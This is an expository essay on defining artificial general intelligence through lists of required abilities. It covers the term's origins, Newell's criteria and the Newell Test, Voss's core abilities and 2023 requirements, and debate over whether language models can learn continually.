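# Defining artificial general intelligence by a list of required abilities

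## What it means to define AGI by a list

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can learn and perform the broad range of tasks that people can. Researchers took up the phrase in the early 2000s, and leading AI companies have since made AGI their main goal. Mitchell (2024), a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, pointed out in *Science* that its meaning is still in dispute. One way to define AGI more exactly is to list what it must be able to do, or what its design must contain.

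### Where the word "general" came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" dates from 1997. Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used it in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, while writing about future weapons. He meant systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that can replace human intelligence in almost any part of an industrial or military operation. Few people in AI seem to have noticed. The field got the term separately a few years later, when Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about ambitious approaches to AI. Goertzel thought its provisional title, "Real AI", was too controversial and emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, a former employee of Goertzel's who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence".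 Goertzel's *Who coined the term "AGI"?* dates this to "2002 or so", while *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, dates it to 2001. Springer published the book in November 2006.

Pennachin and Goertzel wanted a name that would distinguish the subject of their book, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, from most of the AI of the time. Their opening chapter calls the rest "narrow AI", meaning programs that show intelligence in one specialised area, such as playing chess or diagnosing disease. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) points out that Deep Blue could not apply its skill to any other kind of problem without substantial reprogramming.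 It makes the same criticism of Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. To move Watson's technology into insurance or call-centre work, engineers would have had to rewrite much of it and people would have had to score the relevant data by hand, which the paper compares to doing brain surgery on a person who meets a new sort of task.

Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI research when the term "AGI" was new, calls it a pejorative in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* Bryson says it split the field into people doing meaningful work and people wasting their time on games. Some of the work on games, she adds, later helped advance machine intelligence.

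"General" started out as a contrast with Deep Blue. A system that plays chess and also translates French is more general than Deep Blue, but the contrast doesn't settle how many more things a general system must do, or which ones. This question has become more pressing now that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, perform well in many domains. Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction last updated in February 2026, distinguishes four readings of the "G". A general system might be one that can solve all problems (a reading that critics use and that no researcher has proposed as a goal), one that can solve all problems that people can solve, one that can solve all problems that any computer could solve, or one that can at least try any problem that someone can represent to it.

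Using people as the standard is of limited help because human intelligence is itself rather uneven. Pennachin and Goertzel note that most people estimate probability badly in the abstract but much better when the same problem comes in a familiar social setting. The psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further and tells Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, in machines or in nature. Gopnik argues that different problems call for different abilities, which can conflict. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly but are poor long-term planners. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports that four researchers, two of them philosophers, have argued in *Nature* that generally intelligent machines already exist by reasonable standards. Some of this disagreement is about what machines can do, but a good part of it is about what "general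 intelligence" means.

### One property or many

Some researchers define the term by a single property. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, gathered about 70 definitions and condensed them into one, in which intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Another candidate is the capacity to learn new skills efficiently, which IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence* puts first in its account of generality.

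Many of the definitions of intelligence that Legg and Hutter collected are lists, or nearly so. A statement signed by 52 experts mentions reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, comprehending complex ideas, learning quickly and learning from experience. The psychologist Haggerty's definition is just a list of eight nouns, from sensation to reasoning.

A list and a single-property definition can involve many of the same abilities, but only the list makes each one a requirement. Legg and Hutter regard learning, adapting and understanding as implicit in their definition, since these abilities let an agent succeed in many environments. An agent that reached its goals everywhere by some other means would be no less intelligent under their definition, but it would fail a list that included any ability it lacked. A list also lets evaluators test a system item by item and find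 out where it falls short. With a single property, they have one thing to measure, but they must first decide which environments to measure it in, and that decision reintroduces much of the variety that the definition left out.

Wang treats the two styles as different research aims, one to reproduce a collection of cognitive functions and the other to find a general principle. He sees a difficulty in each. Techniques developed separately for different functions are hard to get working together, while a single principle has to account for a great many aspects of cognition. A researcher can pursue both aims. Voss (2002), for example, starts *Essentials of general intelligence* from one property, the ability to learn anything, and then sets out requirements for a system that would have it.

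### Competencies, architecture requirements and tasks

The items on these lists are of different kinds, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

A competency is something an observer can see a system do, regardless of how the system does it. One example is recalling past events, which Adams and colleagues list under memory as "episodic". A tester could tell the system things over a week, then ask on Friday what happened on Tuesday. A correct answer counts whether the system searched a log file or did something closer to what a brain does.

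An architecture requirement is a property that the system's design must have. One requirement in *Cognitive Architecture Requirements for Achieving AGI* (Laird and Wray, 2010) is that the system learn incrementally and "online", meaning bit by bit while it operates. A system that stopped learning when it was released does not qualify, even if at that point it answered every question as well as one that kept learning.

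Architecture here means a cognitive architecture, the fixed, task-independent memories and processes that an agent uses to learn, store and apply knowledge. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes in detail one example, Soar, which dates from the early 1980s. Soar has a working memory for the current situation, long-term memories for skills, facts and past experiences, and a fixed procedure for choosing the next step. A Soar agent asked when it last saw its mother's sister would first look up who the sister is in its memory for facts, then search its memory of past experiences for their latest meeting. Developers have used Soar for robots and for characters in computer games, changing only its knowledge.

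A task is a particular job in a particular setting. The best-known one in this literature is making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. A participant in a 2009 workshop on AGI proposed it and wrote it up in Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*. A robot has to knock on the door of an ordinary house, explain itself to a householder who knows nothing special about robots, find the kitchen, the coffee and the equipment, make the coffee to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may physically help it. The proposer guessed that a ten-year-old could do this in most homes after a week of demonstrations and practice.

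A task like this requires many competencies, including vision, object handling, conversation, planning, and the ability to combine them to reach one goal. That makes it demanding, but it is a poor way to diagnose weaknesses, since a robot that comes back without coffee may have failed at any of them. Adams and colleagues therefore treat tasks as ways to assess competencies within an environment, and want to use several.

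The border between competencies and architecture requirements is less clear. The 2012 article lists "learning" both as an area of competency and, in two separate entries, as a requirement on the architecture. Checking the competency takes a demonstration, while checking the requirement takes an account of the system's design. Pennachin and Goertzel think a definition should stay with demonstrations, because intelligence is "about what, not how". But they allow that the what may imply the how, if some structures are necessary in any sufficiently intelligent system, and they thought researchers in psychology and AI were nowhere near able to tell whether this is so. Anyone who includes architecture requirements in a definition of AGI is assuming that such structures are necessary.

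### Necessary, sufficient, both or neither

A necessary condition for being a grandmother is one that every grandmother meets, such as being a woman or having a child. Those two conditions together are not enough, because plenty of mothers have no grandchildren. If we add the condition that one of her children has a child, the set becomes sufficient, meaning that anyone who meets all the conditions is a grandmother. A condition can also be sufficient without being necessary. Being the mother of somebody's father is enough to make a woman a grandmother, but it isn't necessary, because the mother of somebody's mother is a grandmother too.

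Someone who lists abilities for AGI may claim that each item is necessary, meaning that no system without it is an AGI. They may also claim that the list is sufficient, meaning that any system with every item is an AGI. They can make either claim, both, or neither. A single AGI that lacked an item would show that the item was not necessary. A single system that had every item but plainly was not an AGI would show that the list was not sufficient.

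Laird and Wray hypothesize that their requirements are necessary for human-level intelligence, but they assume that a system could meet all of them and still fall short.

The Turing test, in which a program has to pass for a human in a typed conversation, can be thought of as a list with one item. Pennachin and Goertzel consider passing it sufficient for general intelligence but not necessary, since a machine with no body might be highly intelligent and still be unconvincing when it talks about having the flu. They add that people would likewise do badly at imitating a pocket calculator. Some theorists deny that the test is even sufficient, and the history of chess is a reason for caution. Mitchell recalls that scholars once thought a machine would need general human-level intelligence to beat people at chess, but Deep Blue won without being able to do anything else.

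A list would strictly define AGI if each item were necessary and all the items together were sufficient. Burnell and colleagues come close to offering such a list. They hypothesise that their ten faculties capture the key capabilities that a highly general and highly capable system needs, and they expect a system with a serious weakness in any one of them to fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. But they describe the framework as a starting point and do not claim to give a definitive account of cognition. John Laird doubts that the field will easily get further. In Engadget's *The evolution of cognitive architecture will deliver human-like AI*, Laird says that necessary and sufficient criteria for AGI are very difficult to find because the field is "really a social contract" among the people who choose to work in it.

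Adams and colleagues make neither claim for their list of competencies. They believe a full AGI must have certain competencies, such as the ability to create new concepts when a situation calls for it. But they think a precise list is beyond current science, and they call their own intuitive. They recommend the practice of surveying many competencies more than any particular list, because researchers who skip this step too easily pair a test environment with a few tasks that happen to suit it.

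This is a working checklist, and it differs from a definition in what would count against it. A surveyor's checklist for inspecting houses is bad if surveyors who use it keep missing damp, but a house without a chimney doesn't refute it, as it could refute a definition of a house. Mistaking a checklist for a definition causes trouble, as happened with the coffee task. Its proposer called it a *pons asinorum*, after the early theorem in Euclid at which weak students got stuck, meaning that it was a hurdle an AGI with a body ought to clear. In Scientific American's retelling, AGI "will be achieved" when a machine passes, which turns something close to a necessary condition into a sufficient one.

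### Six lists and two questions

Attempts at such a list include Allen Newell's criteria for a theory of mind (1980 to 2003), Peter Voss's core abilities (from 2002), Laird and Wray's architecture requirements (2010), the competency areas of the AGI roadmap workshop (held in 2009, published in 2012), the ten weighted abilities of "A Definition of AGI" (2025), and the ten cognitive faculties of Google DeepMind's taxonomy (2026).

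The first question about any such list is whether it leaves anything out. If it does, the list is not sufficient, because a system might pass every item and still lack something that people have. Burnell and colleagues note that some aspects of human cognition may not matter in a machine, and that machines may have cognitive processes that people lack. A complete inventory of the human mind could therefore include unnecessary items and still omit relevant ones.

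Even a list with nothing missing could have had its items chosen or grouped differently. Adams and colleagues expect that each of the many approaches to AGI would produce a slightly different list of requirements, and in their table communication is both a heading and an entry under social interaction. If one researcher can split memory in two and another can count planning as part of reasoning, without either being mistaken, then a result such as "eight abilities out of ten" depends partly on how the list's author divided up the abilities.

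## Newell's criteria for a theory of mind, 1980 to 2003

Allen Newell, a computer scientist and psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, was one of the founders of AI. He drew up his lists before anyone spoke of AGI, to set out what a theory of the human mind has to account for. He also developed Soar, his own attempt at such a theory, with Paul Rosenbloom and John Laird.

### Why one theory should meet many constraints

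Newell thought psychologists were collecting findings without getting much closer to an account of the whole mind. Newell (1972) listed phenomena they studied separately, from how people perceive chess positions to their better memory for the last few items on a list, and argued that either/or questions about such phenomena drove much of the research. Twenty years later he was still complaining, this time that theorists of short-term memory each proposed some limit on what people can hold in mind, but none had shown that a person with that limit could function intelligently. A theory might predict the results of a memory experiment perfectly but wrongly imply that nobody can follow a story, and an experimenter who ran only memory experiments would never discover the error.

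A more general reason, given in *Symbolic architectures for cognition* (Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird, 1989), is that almost everything a person does involves perception, memory, decision and movement together, so someone who studies one of these alone has to leave the rest unexplained. Newell's remedy was to require a single theory to meet many criteria at once.

### The physical symbol system hypothesis

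Newell and Herbert Simon had published a much simpler claim in 1976. Their physical symbol system hypothesis holds that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action".

A physical symbol system stores, combines and interprets symbol structures, and exists in some material, such as circuits or neurons. Newell and colleagues describe four functions it needs. Its memory holds the structures. Its symbols give access to structures stored elsewhere, as an address does in a computer, because no single place can hold all the knowledge a task might require. Its operations build new structures from old ones. It can also interpret some structures as instructions and carry them out. Because its operations can build new instructions, the system can in effect write programs for itself, and with enough memory and reliable parts it can carry out any computation.

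The physical symbol system hypothesis has two parts. The necessity claim is that any generally intelligent system will turn out, on analysis, to be a symbol system. The sufficiency claim is that a large enough symbol system could be organised to act intelligently. An office computer that runs the payroll is a symbol system that nobody thinks is intelligent, but this is consistent with the hypothesis because nobody has organised the computer to act intelligently. Being a symbol system is therefore no use as a test for AGI, since every ordinary computer would pass.

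Necessity is the riskier claim, because one generally intelligent system without symbol structures would refute it. Newell and his co-authors conceded in 1989 that researchers disagreed about whether every architecture must be symbolic. In 2010, Laird and Wray listed being a symbol system as one of twelve requirements. Large language models have not settled whether symbol structures are necessary, because engineers do not build such structures into them and researchers dispute whether training produces them.

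### From one claim to thirteen criteria

Newell's *Physical symbol systems* (1980) calls the notion of a physical symbol system the most fundamental contribution AI and computer science had so far made to the study of the mind. Most of the paper is a proof that such a system is universal, meaning that it can carry out any computation. The first list of criteria, which has thirteen items, takes up less than two pages.

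Universality was Newell's most important criterion, but theorists can't use it to determine which architecture people have. Computer scientists have invented many kinds of universal machine, and each can simulate all the others. So Newell and colleagues put flexible behaviour first on their list of ten requirements, and explain that the purpose of the list is to set further requirements. An architecture that could in principle compute anything might still be too slow to catch a ball, or might slow to a standstill once it had learned as much as an adult knows.

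Newell's 1990 book *Unified Theories of Cognition* again lists thirteen criteria, but not quite the same ones. He merged the use of vast knowledge with robust behaviour in the face of surprises, and merged two entries about physical realization. He also split development in two, adding growth from an embryo, and included life in a social community, which had already appeared in the 1989 chapter.

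Newell doesn't seem to have minded whether the items overlapped. The 1989 chapter acknowledges that using symbols and using language might be the same thing, but keeps both because the list aims for coverage and doesn't try to make its items independent. It also says there is no way to know how complete the list is.

### The Newell Test

John Anderson and Christian Lebiere, both at Carnegie Mellon, turned the criteria into a test for theories of cognition in 2003, eleven years after Newell's death. Their article *The Newell Test for a theory of cognition* has twelve criteria, ten of them word for word from the 1980 list. They combined the two entries about physical realization and rewrote the one about symbols. Newell had required that the mind use symbols and abstractions, which is a requirement about architecture. Anderson and Lebiere thought he had confused a mechanism with its function,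 so they replaced the requirement with an ability, asking whether a theory can explain how people combine different pieces of knowledge, as in an analogy.

They applied the criteria to two theories. One was ACT-R, their own cognitive architecture, which combines a memory for facts with a set of if-then rules and uses numbers to decide which fact to retrieve and which rule to apply. The other was classical connectionism, their name for the mainstream neural-network models of the 1980s and 1990s, in which simple units pass signals to one another and learning adjusts the strength of the connections.

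Anderson and Lebiere at first gave letter grades, and only to their own theory, ACT-R. After reviewers persuaded them to include a second theory, connectionism, they decided that it made no sense to grade their own theory in competition with somebody else's. They instead ranked the criteria within each theory, giving each theory one "best", four "better", two "mixed", four "worse" and one "worst". ACT-R's "worse" for language means that it does worse on language than on most other criteria. It doesn't show whether connectionism does better on language.

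| Criterion | What a theory has to account for | Concerns | Connectionism | ACT-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible behaviour | People can learn almost any cognitive task | Behaviour | Mixed | Better |
| Real-time performance | People think and learn at a certain speed | Behaviour | Worse | Best |
| Adaptive behaviour | What people compute serves their needs | Behaviour | Better | Better |
| Vast knowledge base | People find the relevant item among everything they know | Behaviour | Worse | Mixed |
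| Dynamic behaviour | People cope with errors and a changing world | Behaviour | Mixed | Better |
| Knowledge integration | People draw inferences, analogies and metaphors | Behaviour | Worse | Mixed |
| Natural language | People can, for example, read a passage and answer questions on it | Behaviour | Better | Worse |
| Consciousness | People have self-awareness, and also perceive and learn some things without it | Behaviour | Worse | Worse |
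| Learning | People acquire facts, memories of events, skills and conditioned responses | Behaviour | Better | Better |
| Development | Abilities unfold as a child grows | Origins | Better | Worse |
| Evolution | Human minds evolved, and differ from those of other animals | Origins | Worst | Worst |
| Brain | Brain tissue carries out the whole process | Realization in a brain | Best | Worse |

Consciousness fits least well under behaviour. Anderson and Lebiere in effect treated it as behaviour by grading only whether a theory can reproduce phenomena such as subliminal perception and explain their function.

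The grades for real-time performance and for the brain are nearly opposite, with ACT-R ahead on the first and connectionism ahead on the second. ACT-R specifies how long each processing step takes, and undergraduates in Anderson and Lebiere's classes were building models that predicted people's absolute response times without adjusting any parameters to fit the data. Connectionist modellers tended to convert unit activity into seconds by a largely arbitrary formula, and the number of training rounds their networks needed bore little relation to human practice. Connectionists had a well-developed position on how networks of neurons produce thought, although critics doubted that real neurons learn in the way the models assumed. Anderson and Lebiere had matched the parts of ACT-R to brain regions only tentatively, with some support from brain imaging.

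These grades were for the models of 2003. Connectionism got "better" for language, even though the authors thought its models were hardly ready to take the SAT, the American college-entrance exam. Large language models, which are also neural networks, now do well on such exams, and the "worse" that connectionism got for its stock of knowledge would seem wrong for them.

### What the critics said

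The journal printed two dozen commentaries with the article, some of them about what the list leaves out. Petros Gelepithis named emotion, creativity, social cognition and culture, and pointed out that Anderson and Lebiere had omitted the one social item in Newell's 1990 list. David Spurrett wanted a criterion for embodiment. He noted that people who play Tetris often rotate a falling block on the screen to see whether it will fit, because this is quicker and more reliable than rotating it in their heads. A theory limited to what happens inside the head would leave out part of how they solve the problem.

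Anderson and Lebiere accepted emotion and social behaviour as good additions. They replied that they had never claimed the list was exhaustive, and that they had used Newell's because they wanted a manageable number of criteria from an outside authority. This is a fair answer to the suspicion that they chose criteria to suit ACT-R, but it gives no reason to think that these twelve are the right ones. The philosopher Joseph Agassi had objected that the exercise tests theories against the criteria without testing the criteria themselves.

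Richard Young objected to treating flexible behaviour as universality. A system either is universal or isn't, whereas people find some things easy and others hard. Young proposed that the same things should be easy or hard for an architecture as for people. Niels Taatgen worried that the test as a whole rewards a theory for covering more of human behaviour but gives too little weight to what the theory rules out. An unrestricted universal machine could imitate any behaviour, including behaviour that no human has ever shown, and would explain nothing. Anderson and Lebiere called Young's version superior to their own and recommended Taatgen's refinements.

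The grading was vague, as they had admitted in the article. They had not found objective measures for several criteria, and they judged development and evolution largely subjectively. This left graders a lot of room. In one commentary, Paul Verschure gave his own theory, a robot-control architecture called DAC, three "bests" and no "worst", which the scale doesn't allow. He also concluded that the test was not yet mature enough to be a gold standard.

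Several connectionists thought the authors had chosen a weak version of connectionism for the comparison. Stephen Grossberg called it a straw man and argued that his own neural models met the criteria at least as well. James McClelland and colleagues, whose work was close to the prototype of classical connectionism, denied ignoring symbolic thought. They argued that such thought emerges from simpler processes and that symbolic models sometimes describe it approximately.

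Anderson and Lebiere replied that nobody would trust them to judge between their own theory and another, and that they had made no such comparison. They wanted to find out where each theory needed more work. The ranking is consistent with this, since it gives every theory the same set of grades. Wayne Gray, Michael Schoelles and Christopher Myers still used it to compare the theories. They picked the six criteria most relevant to designing equipment for human users, counted one "best" and four "betters" for ACT-R against two "betters" for connectionism, and took this as support for their choice of ACT-R. But the counts over all twelve criteria are equal by design, so a lead on six of them only shows that ACT-R's relative strengths lie in those six. The grades can't show that ACT-R was the better choice for their purpose, though it may well have been.

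### Using the criteria for a machine

Anderson and Lebiere noted that a system could conceivably satisfy every criterion and still not correspond to the human mind. Because this would be a serious failing in a theory of the mind, they wanted any final list to put accurate prediction of experimental results first. The same mismatch would not count against a machine proposed as an AGI.

Some of the criteria are unnecessary for a machine. An AGI could run on computer chips, so it needn't be realizable in a brain, and engineers could design it, so it needn't have evolved. There is also much less reason to require development, since a machine, unlike a child, might have its abilities from the day it is switched on.

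Real-time performance remains a requirement, but its meaning changes. In a theory of the mind, it means matching human speed, including where people are slow. ACT-R can't press a button within a tenth of a second of seeing a signal, and it can't remember a long list of digits read out at one per second unless it has learned memory techniques. ACT-R's developers count these limits as successes because people have them too, though in a machine they would be defects. But Newell and colleagues base the requirement on the environment, where threats and opportunities come and go at their own pace. That reason applies to machines as well, since a robot crossing a road faces the same traffic as a person.

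Anderson and Lebiere's reasons for including flexible behaviour and learning apply almost unchanged to machines. A system that can't respond in whatever way a situation requires can hardly be intelligent, and no system can know in advance everything it will need to know about a changing world. Flexibility needs a stricter reading than universality, though, because a new laptop is already universal, apart from its finite memory. Their example of air-traffic control is more useful, because people can become expert at it even though nothing in their evolution prepared them for it, and a machine could fail to do the same.

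Self-awareness is harder to justify as a requirement for AGI. A theory of the human mind has to include it because people have it, but a list for AGI needs another reason, and Newell and his co-authors admitted in the 1989 chapter that its function is not evident. The closest they came to a reason was metacognition, a system's ability to monitor and control its own thinking, which helps it judge what it can do in a given situation. They thought the relation between metacognition and a full sense of self was still obscure.

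## Voss's core abilities, 2002 to 2023

Peter Voss came to AI from business software, as he recounts in a recent Boom Room interview, *The Man Who Named AGI Says We're Doing AI Wrong*. His company's accounting package sold well enough for him to take the company public, but it gave an error message or crashed whenever a programmer had failed to anticipate something. After selling up, he spent five years studying philosophy, psychology and AI, and in 2001 he started a company to build a machine that could learn for itself. *Essentials of general intelligence*, which appeared online in August 2002 and later became a chapter of Goertzel and Pennachin's book, sets out what such a machine would need. Voss wanted a short specification he could build from, whereas Newell had wanted criteria for judging theories of the mind.

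### The ability to learn anything

Voss defines general intelligence as the basic skills, not tied to any particular subject, that a system needs for "acquiring a wide range of domain-specific knowledge". Under this definition, a program whose engineers have loaded it with medical facts is less generally intelligent than one that knows no medicine but could learn it. Voss accepts that generality can weaken performance at a particular task. He writes that, other things being equal, Deep Blue would not have become chess champion if IBM had also designed it to learn language, direct air traffic and diagnose illness.

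Voss sets three conditions for learning. It must be autonomous, so that the system learns from what it senses and from its own experiments. It must be goal-directed, and therefore selective, because the world contains far more detail than any system can use. And it must be adaptive, so that new knowledge builds on old knowledge, fits the context and changes when goals or surroundings change.

A system that learns like this needs senses and adaptive outputs, both of which may be virtual, and a coherent way to store what it learns. These are the three core requirements for its architecture. Voss then names five foundational abilities that the architecture must support. One of his proposed tests, a simulated security monitor, gives an idea of what these abilities involve.

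The monitor watches video screens and alarm panels for a site such as a factory. It must learn what normal looks like just by watching, learn minor disturbances from examples, and report anything else as serious. This requires it to remember and recognise patterns. Voss's design stores features of a scene with a tolerance for how much they may vary, merges near-duplicates, and deletes patterns that turn out not to matter.

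The system must also relate patterns by similarity, difference and association. If two events often occur together, noticing one should make the system more ready to recognise the other. It must also learn and perform actions, which for Voss include adjusting its own senses. The monitor normally scans at low resolution and has to learn to scan in more detail when something seems wrong.

The fourth ability is to evaluate and encode feedback from a goal system, so that helpful actions become more likely in similar situations. The fifth is the system's ability to adjust its own control parameters, such as how much noise it tolerates, how fast it learns and how much it explores. Voss calls this metacognitive control, although much of it is closer to adjusting settings than to recognising a misunderstanding.

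Feedback matters more in the maze explorer, another of the tests. The system steers a figure through a two-dimensional world of objects, some of them moving, and has to find hidden good objects while avoiding bad ones. If it recognised every object but couldn't learn what happens after touching each kind, it would keep running into the bad ones. It would do no better if it learned this but couldn't learn to steer. Voss wanted to find out whether the abilities supported each other without a programmer stepping in.

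Voss admitted that programs had done all these tasks before. The new part would be one system doing them without any task-specific programming: "It is not what is being done, but how it is done." Pennachin and Goertzel, in the same book, thought a definition of intelligence should be about what a system does. Voss's emphasis on how makes success in the maze hard to interpret, because a program written for mazes might behave the same way. The obvious check is to move the system to the security screens and see whether it can learn that job too, which is presumably why he proposed several quite different tests.

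### Whether five abilities are enough

Voss expected any AGI to need these abilities in some form, and he thought they would be enough. In a section of the essay written with Shane Legg, he contrasted this belief with the view that intelligence is always specific to some ecological niche, a view common at the time among researchers who studied robots and simulated animals. Voss and Legg replied that people cope with many problems far outside any human niche.

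Voss held that language, logic and abstract thought are elaborations of the core abilities and need "no additional foundational functions", a view he knew was controversial. He therefore planned to leave language and formal logic for later, and he called work on them at that stage a wasteful distraction.

As evidence, Voss wrote that psychology points to general pattern processing as the basis of all higher thought. He added that the differences between humans and other higher animals seem small, judging by genetics, the time evolution has had to produce them, and child development. He concluded that getting from animal to human cognition takes "only modest structural improvements".

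The evolutionary argument is good evidence against a long list of new mental mechanisms, because evolution had little time to produce them, but it is much weaker evidence against one or two. A small structural change can make possible something that no amount of the existing structure would. Voss now tells Boom Room that animals cannot stack abstractions on top of abstractions to reach ideas such as honour or government, and that they can think about their own thinking only to an extremely limited extent, if at all. These are two of the three things he says make human intelligence special. He could reply that both grow out of abilities animals already have, but that is the point in dispute, and the small genetic difference doesn't settle it.

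The claim would be in doubt if a system had all five abilities, plenty of memory and good teaching, but still could not learn a language or follow a proof until its engineers added another mechanism. A defender could reply that the five abilities weren't yet good enough, or that the added mechanism was an elaboration of them. For example, Voss's 2002 list of future work includes "internal activation feedback", which would let the system keep processing without sensory input. He regarded this as derived from the foundations, but others might reasonably call it a sixth foundation. A fair test would require agreement beforehand on what counts as a foundation.

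Voss's project has not provided that test so far. The commercial versions of his system, which handled customer enquiries, relied on many hand-written rules for language, logic and business. In *The Secret is Out*, his recent account of the company's plans, Voss says he knowingly took this shortcut to get a product to market. The company returned to AGI in late 2024, and has since removed the rules and begun teaching the system roughly as one would teach a small child. Voss says its language and reasoning are at the level of a three- or four-year-old, and that work on the five-year-old level is under way. He thinks his team of 12 could reach adult level in 18 to 24 months with about 50 more people. If the system reaches adult level without new mechanisms, that will be strong support for the 2002 claim.

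Large language models offer some indirect evidence for Voss's view that language and logic can develop from general pattern learning. Their designers did not build in a grammar or a system of logic, but the models learned to write fluently and to reason. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. The models offer less support for the rest of his theory, because they learned from enormous amounts of human writing and skipped the animal-level stage that he thought should come first.

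### Helen Keller and Stephen Hawking

Voss kept senses and outputs on his list but thought they could be very simple. He argued that rich senses and skilled movement cannot be essential to AGI, since the American author Helen Keller was deaf and blind, the physicist Stephen Hawking was almost completely paralysed for much of his life, and both were highly intelligent. In 2002, simple senses and outputs were mainly a way to save money on a prototype, but by 2023 they had become part of the goal. *Concepts is All You Need* (Voss and Jovanović, 2023) describes a "Helen Hawking" AGI with a powerful mind but limited senses and dexterity, which might need only a computer screen, some text or sound, a mouse and a keyboard.

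Taken separately, Keller's case shows that sight and hearing aren't necessary for general intelligence, and Hawking's shows that continued use of one's limbs isn't. The two cases don't show whether a person without any of these abilities could have learned what Keller and Hawking learned. Keller learned language through her hands, from a teacher who spelled words into her palm. Hawking could see and hear, and had moved about normally until he was a young man. Voss and Jovanović recognize part of this difficulty when they note that blind people get a sense of depth from touch and sound, which an AGI confined to a desktop might lack.

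The argument also affects which tests are fair. A Helen Hawking AGI would fail the coffee task because it has no body, and Voss would not count that against it. But he tells Boom Room that an AGI should by definition be able to learn to drive a car in about 30 hours, as a person would. Driving requires much more sight and control than a Helen Hawking AGI is meant to have.

### The twelve requirements of 2023

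Voss worked on a longer list with Mlađan Jovanović, a computer scientist at Singidunum University in Belgrade. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (Voss and Jovanović, 2023) gives twelve "essential requirements". The table pairs each with the closest match in the 2002 essay.

| Requirement in 2023 | Closest match in 2002 |
|---|---|
| Learn objects, actions and sequences autonomously, with their context | Autonomous learning; remembering patterns |
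| Learn them incrementally, in real time, as part of one body of knowledge | Adaptive learning |
| Identify known things from partial or similar input | Recognising patterns |
| Generalise, and form new concepts and analogies | Relating patterns |
| Connect words with concepts, and learn language by understanding it | An elaboration, left for later |
| Learn sequences of actions, and when to use them, by imitation, trial and error, instruction and other means | Learning actions; encoding feedback |
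| Adapt or unlearn existing knowledge and skills | Adaptive learning |
| Reason abstractly, including planning and reasoning about other minds | An elaboration, left for later |
| Reason about and control its own thinking | Adjusting control parameters, but much broader |
| Search for solutions and solve problems | An elaboration, left for later |
| Have and use short-term and long-term memory | Storing knowledge |
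| Focus on selected features, outside or inside the system | Goal-directed learning; controlling the senses |

Language, abstract reasoning and problem solving now have their own lines, and abstract reasoning includes theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know and want. This longer list can be consistent with Voss's earlier idea that the foundations are enough, because the five abilities were meant to be what a system starts with, while most of the twelve describe what a finished AGI can do. An AGI could learn language, for example, without starting with a separate faculty for it.

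The 2023 papers mostly fit this second reading. In them, an AGI must "learn language", and the roadmap in *Concepts is All You Need* leaves theory of mind until after the system has reached what the paper calls graduate level. Voss has since restated the old claim in *The Secret is Out*, where he writes that evolution made people intelligent with "relatively simple mechanisms", among them pattern learning, prediction, association, generalisation and imitation, and that his system relies mainly on the same ones.

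Voss and Jovanović, however, say that an AGI design must have reasoning mechanisms and metacognitive control as well as learning abilities. They also say that any workable design must include "cognitive emotions" such as surprise, confusion and boredom, which are not among the twelve. If engineers have to supply the reasoning mechanisms, these look much like the additional functions that Voss said in 2002 nobody would need. He seems to have kept the claim but become less strict about what counts as a foundation.

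The 2023 list is presented more modestly, as "not exhaustive", so a system that met all twelve requirements might still not be an AGI.

### Can language models learn on the job?

Voss and Jovanović thought it "extremely unlikely" that large language models would grow into AGI with fairly minor improvements. They argued that the models make things up, cannot reason robustly, and acquire almost all their knowledge before anybody uses them. Further training may make a neural network lose abilities it had before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. They also called reliability, predictability and non-toxicity hard requirements for human-level AGI, though none of these is among their twelve abilities and many people would fail all three.

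They supported this with an experiment in August 2023. They gave three systems 419 simple statements, some of which corrected earlier ones (Tina wants a dog and a cat, then only a cat), and asked 737 questions. Voss's system, Aigo, scored 89%, Anthropic's Claude 2 scored 35%, and OpenAI's GPT-4 scored under 1%. The version of GPT-4 they used could process only about 8,000 tokens, or fragments of words, at once, so the result has little bearing on later models. The test was also the company's own, although the same paper recommends that outsiders design such benchmarks to avoid testing only what a system can already do.

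The objection about reasoning no longer holds, as GPT-6 Astra's mathematics shows, and the objection about learning is now Voss's main argument. *LLMs are not the Path to AGI* defines AGI as a system that can learn "incrementally, in real time, by itself" to do any cognitive task a competent person can. Voss tells Boom Room that language models cannot learn this way as long as they depend on reinforcement learning or on back-propagation, the standard method for training neural networks, which adjusts each connection according to how much it contributed to an error. Many people who disagree with him about language models share the worry. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem", and that OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed.

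"Never" now looks too strong, because training with back-propagation can add lasting knowledge without wiping out the old. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) reports experiments in which six models were trained further on text from after their original cut-off dates. The models took in new knowledge, although one family gained little, and five of the six also got better at questions about the earlier period. But this is still training on a large body of text, whereas a call-centre worker has to apply a new refund policy within minutes of learning it.

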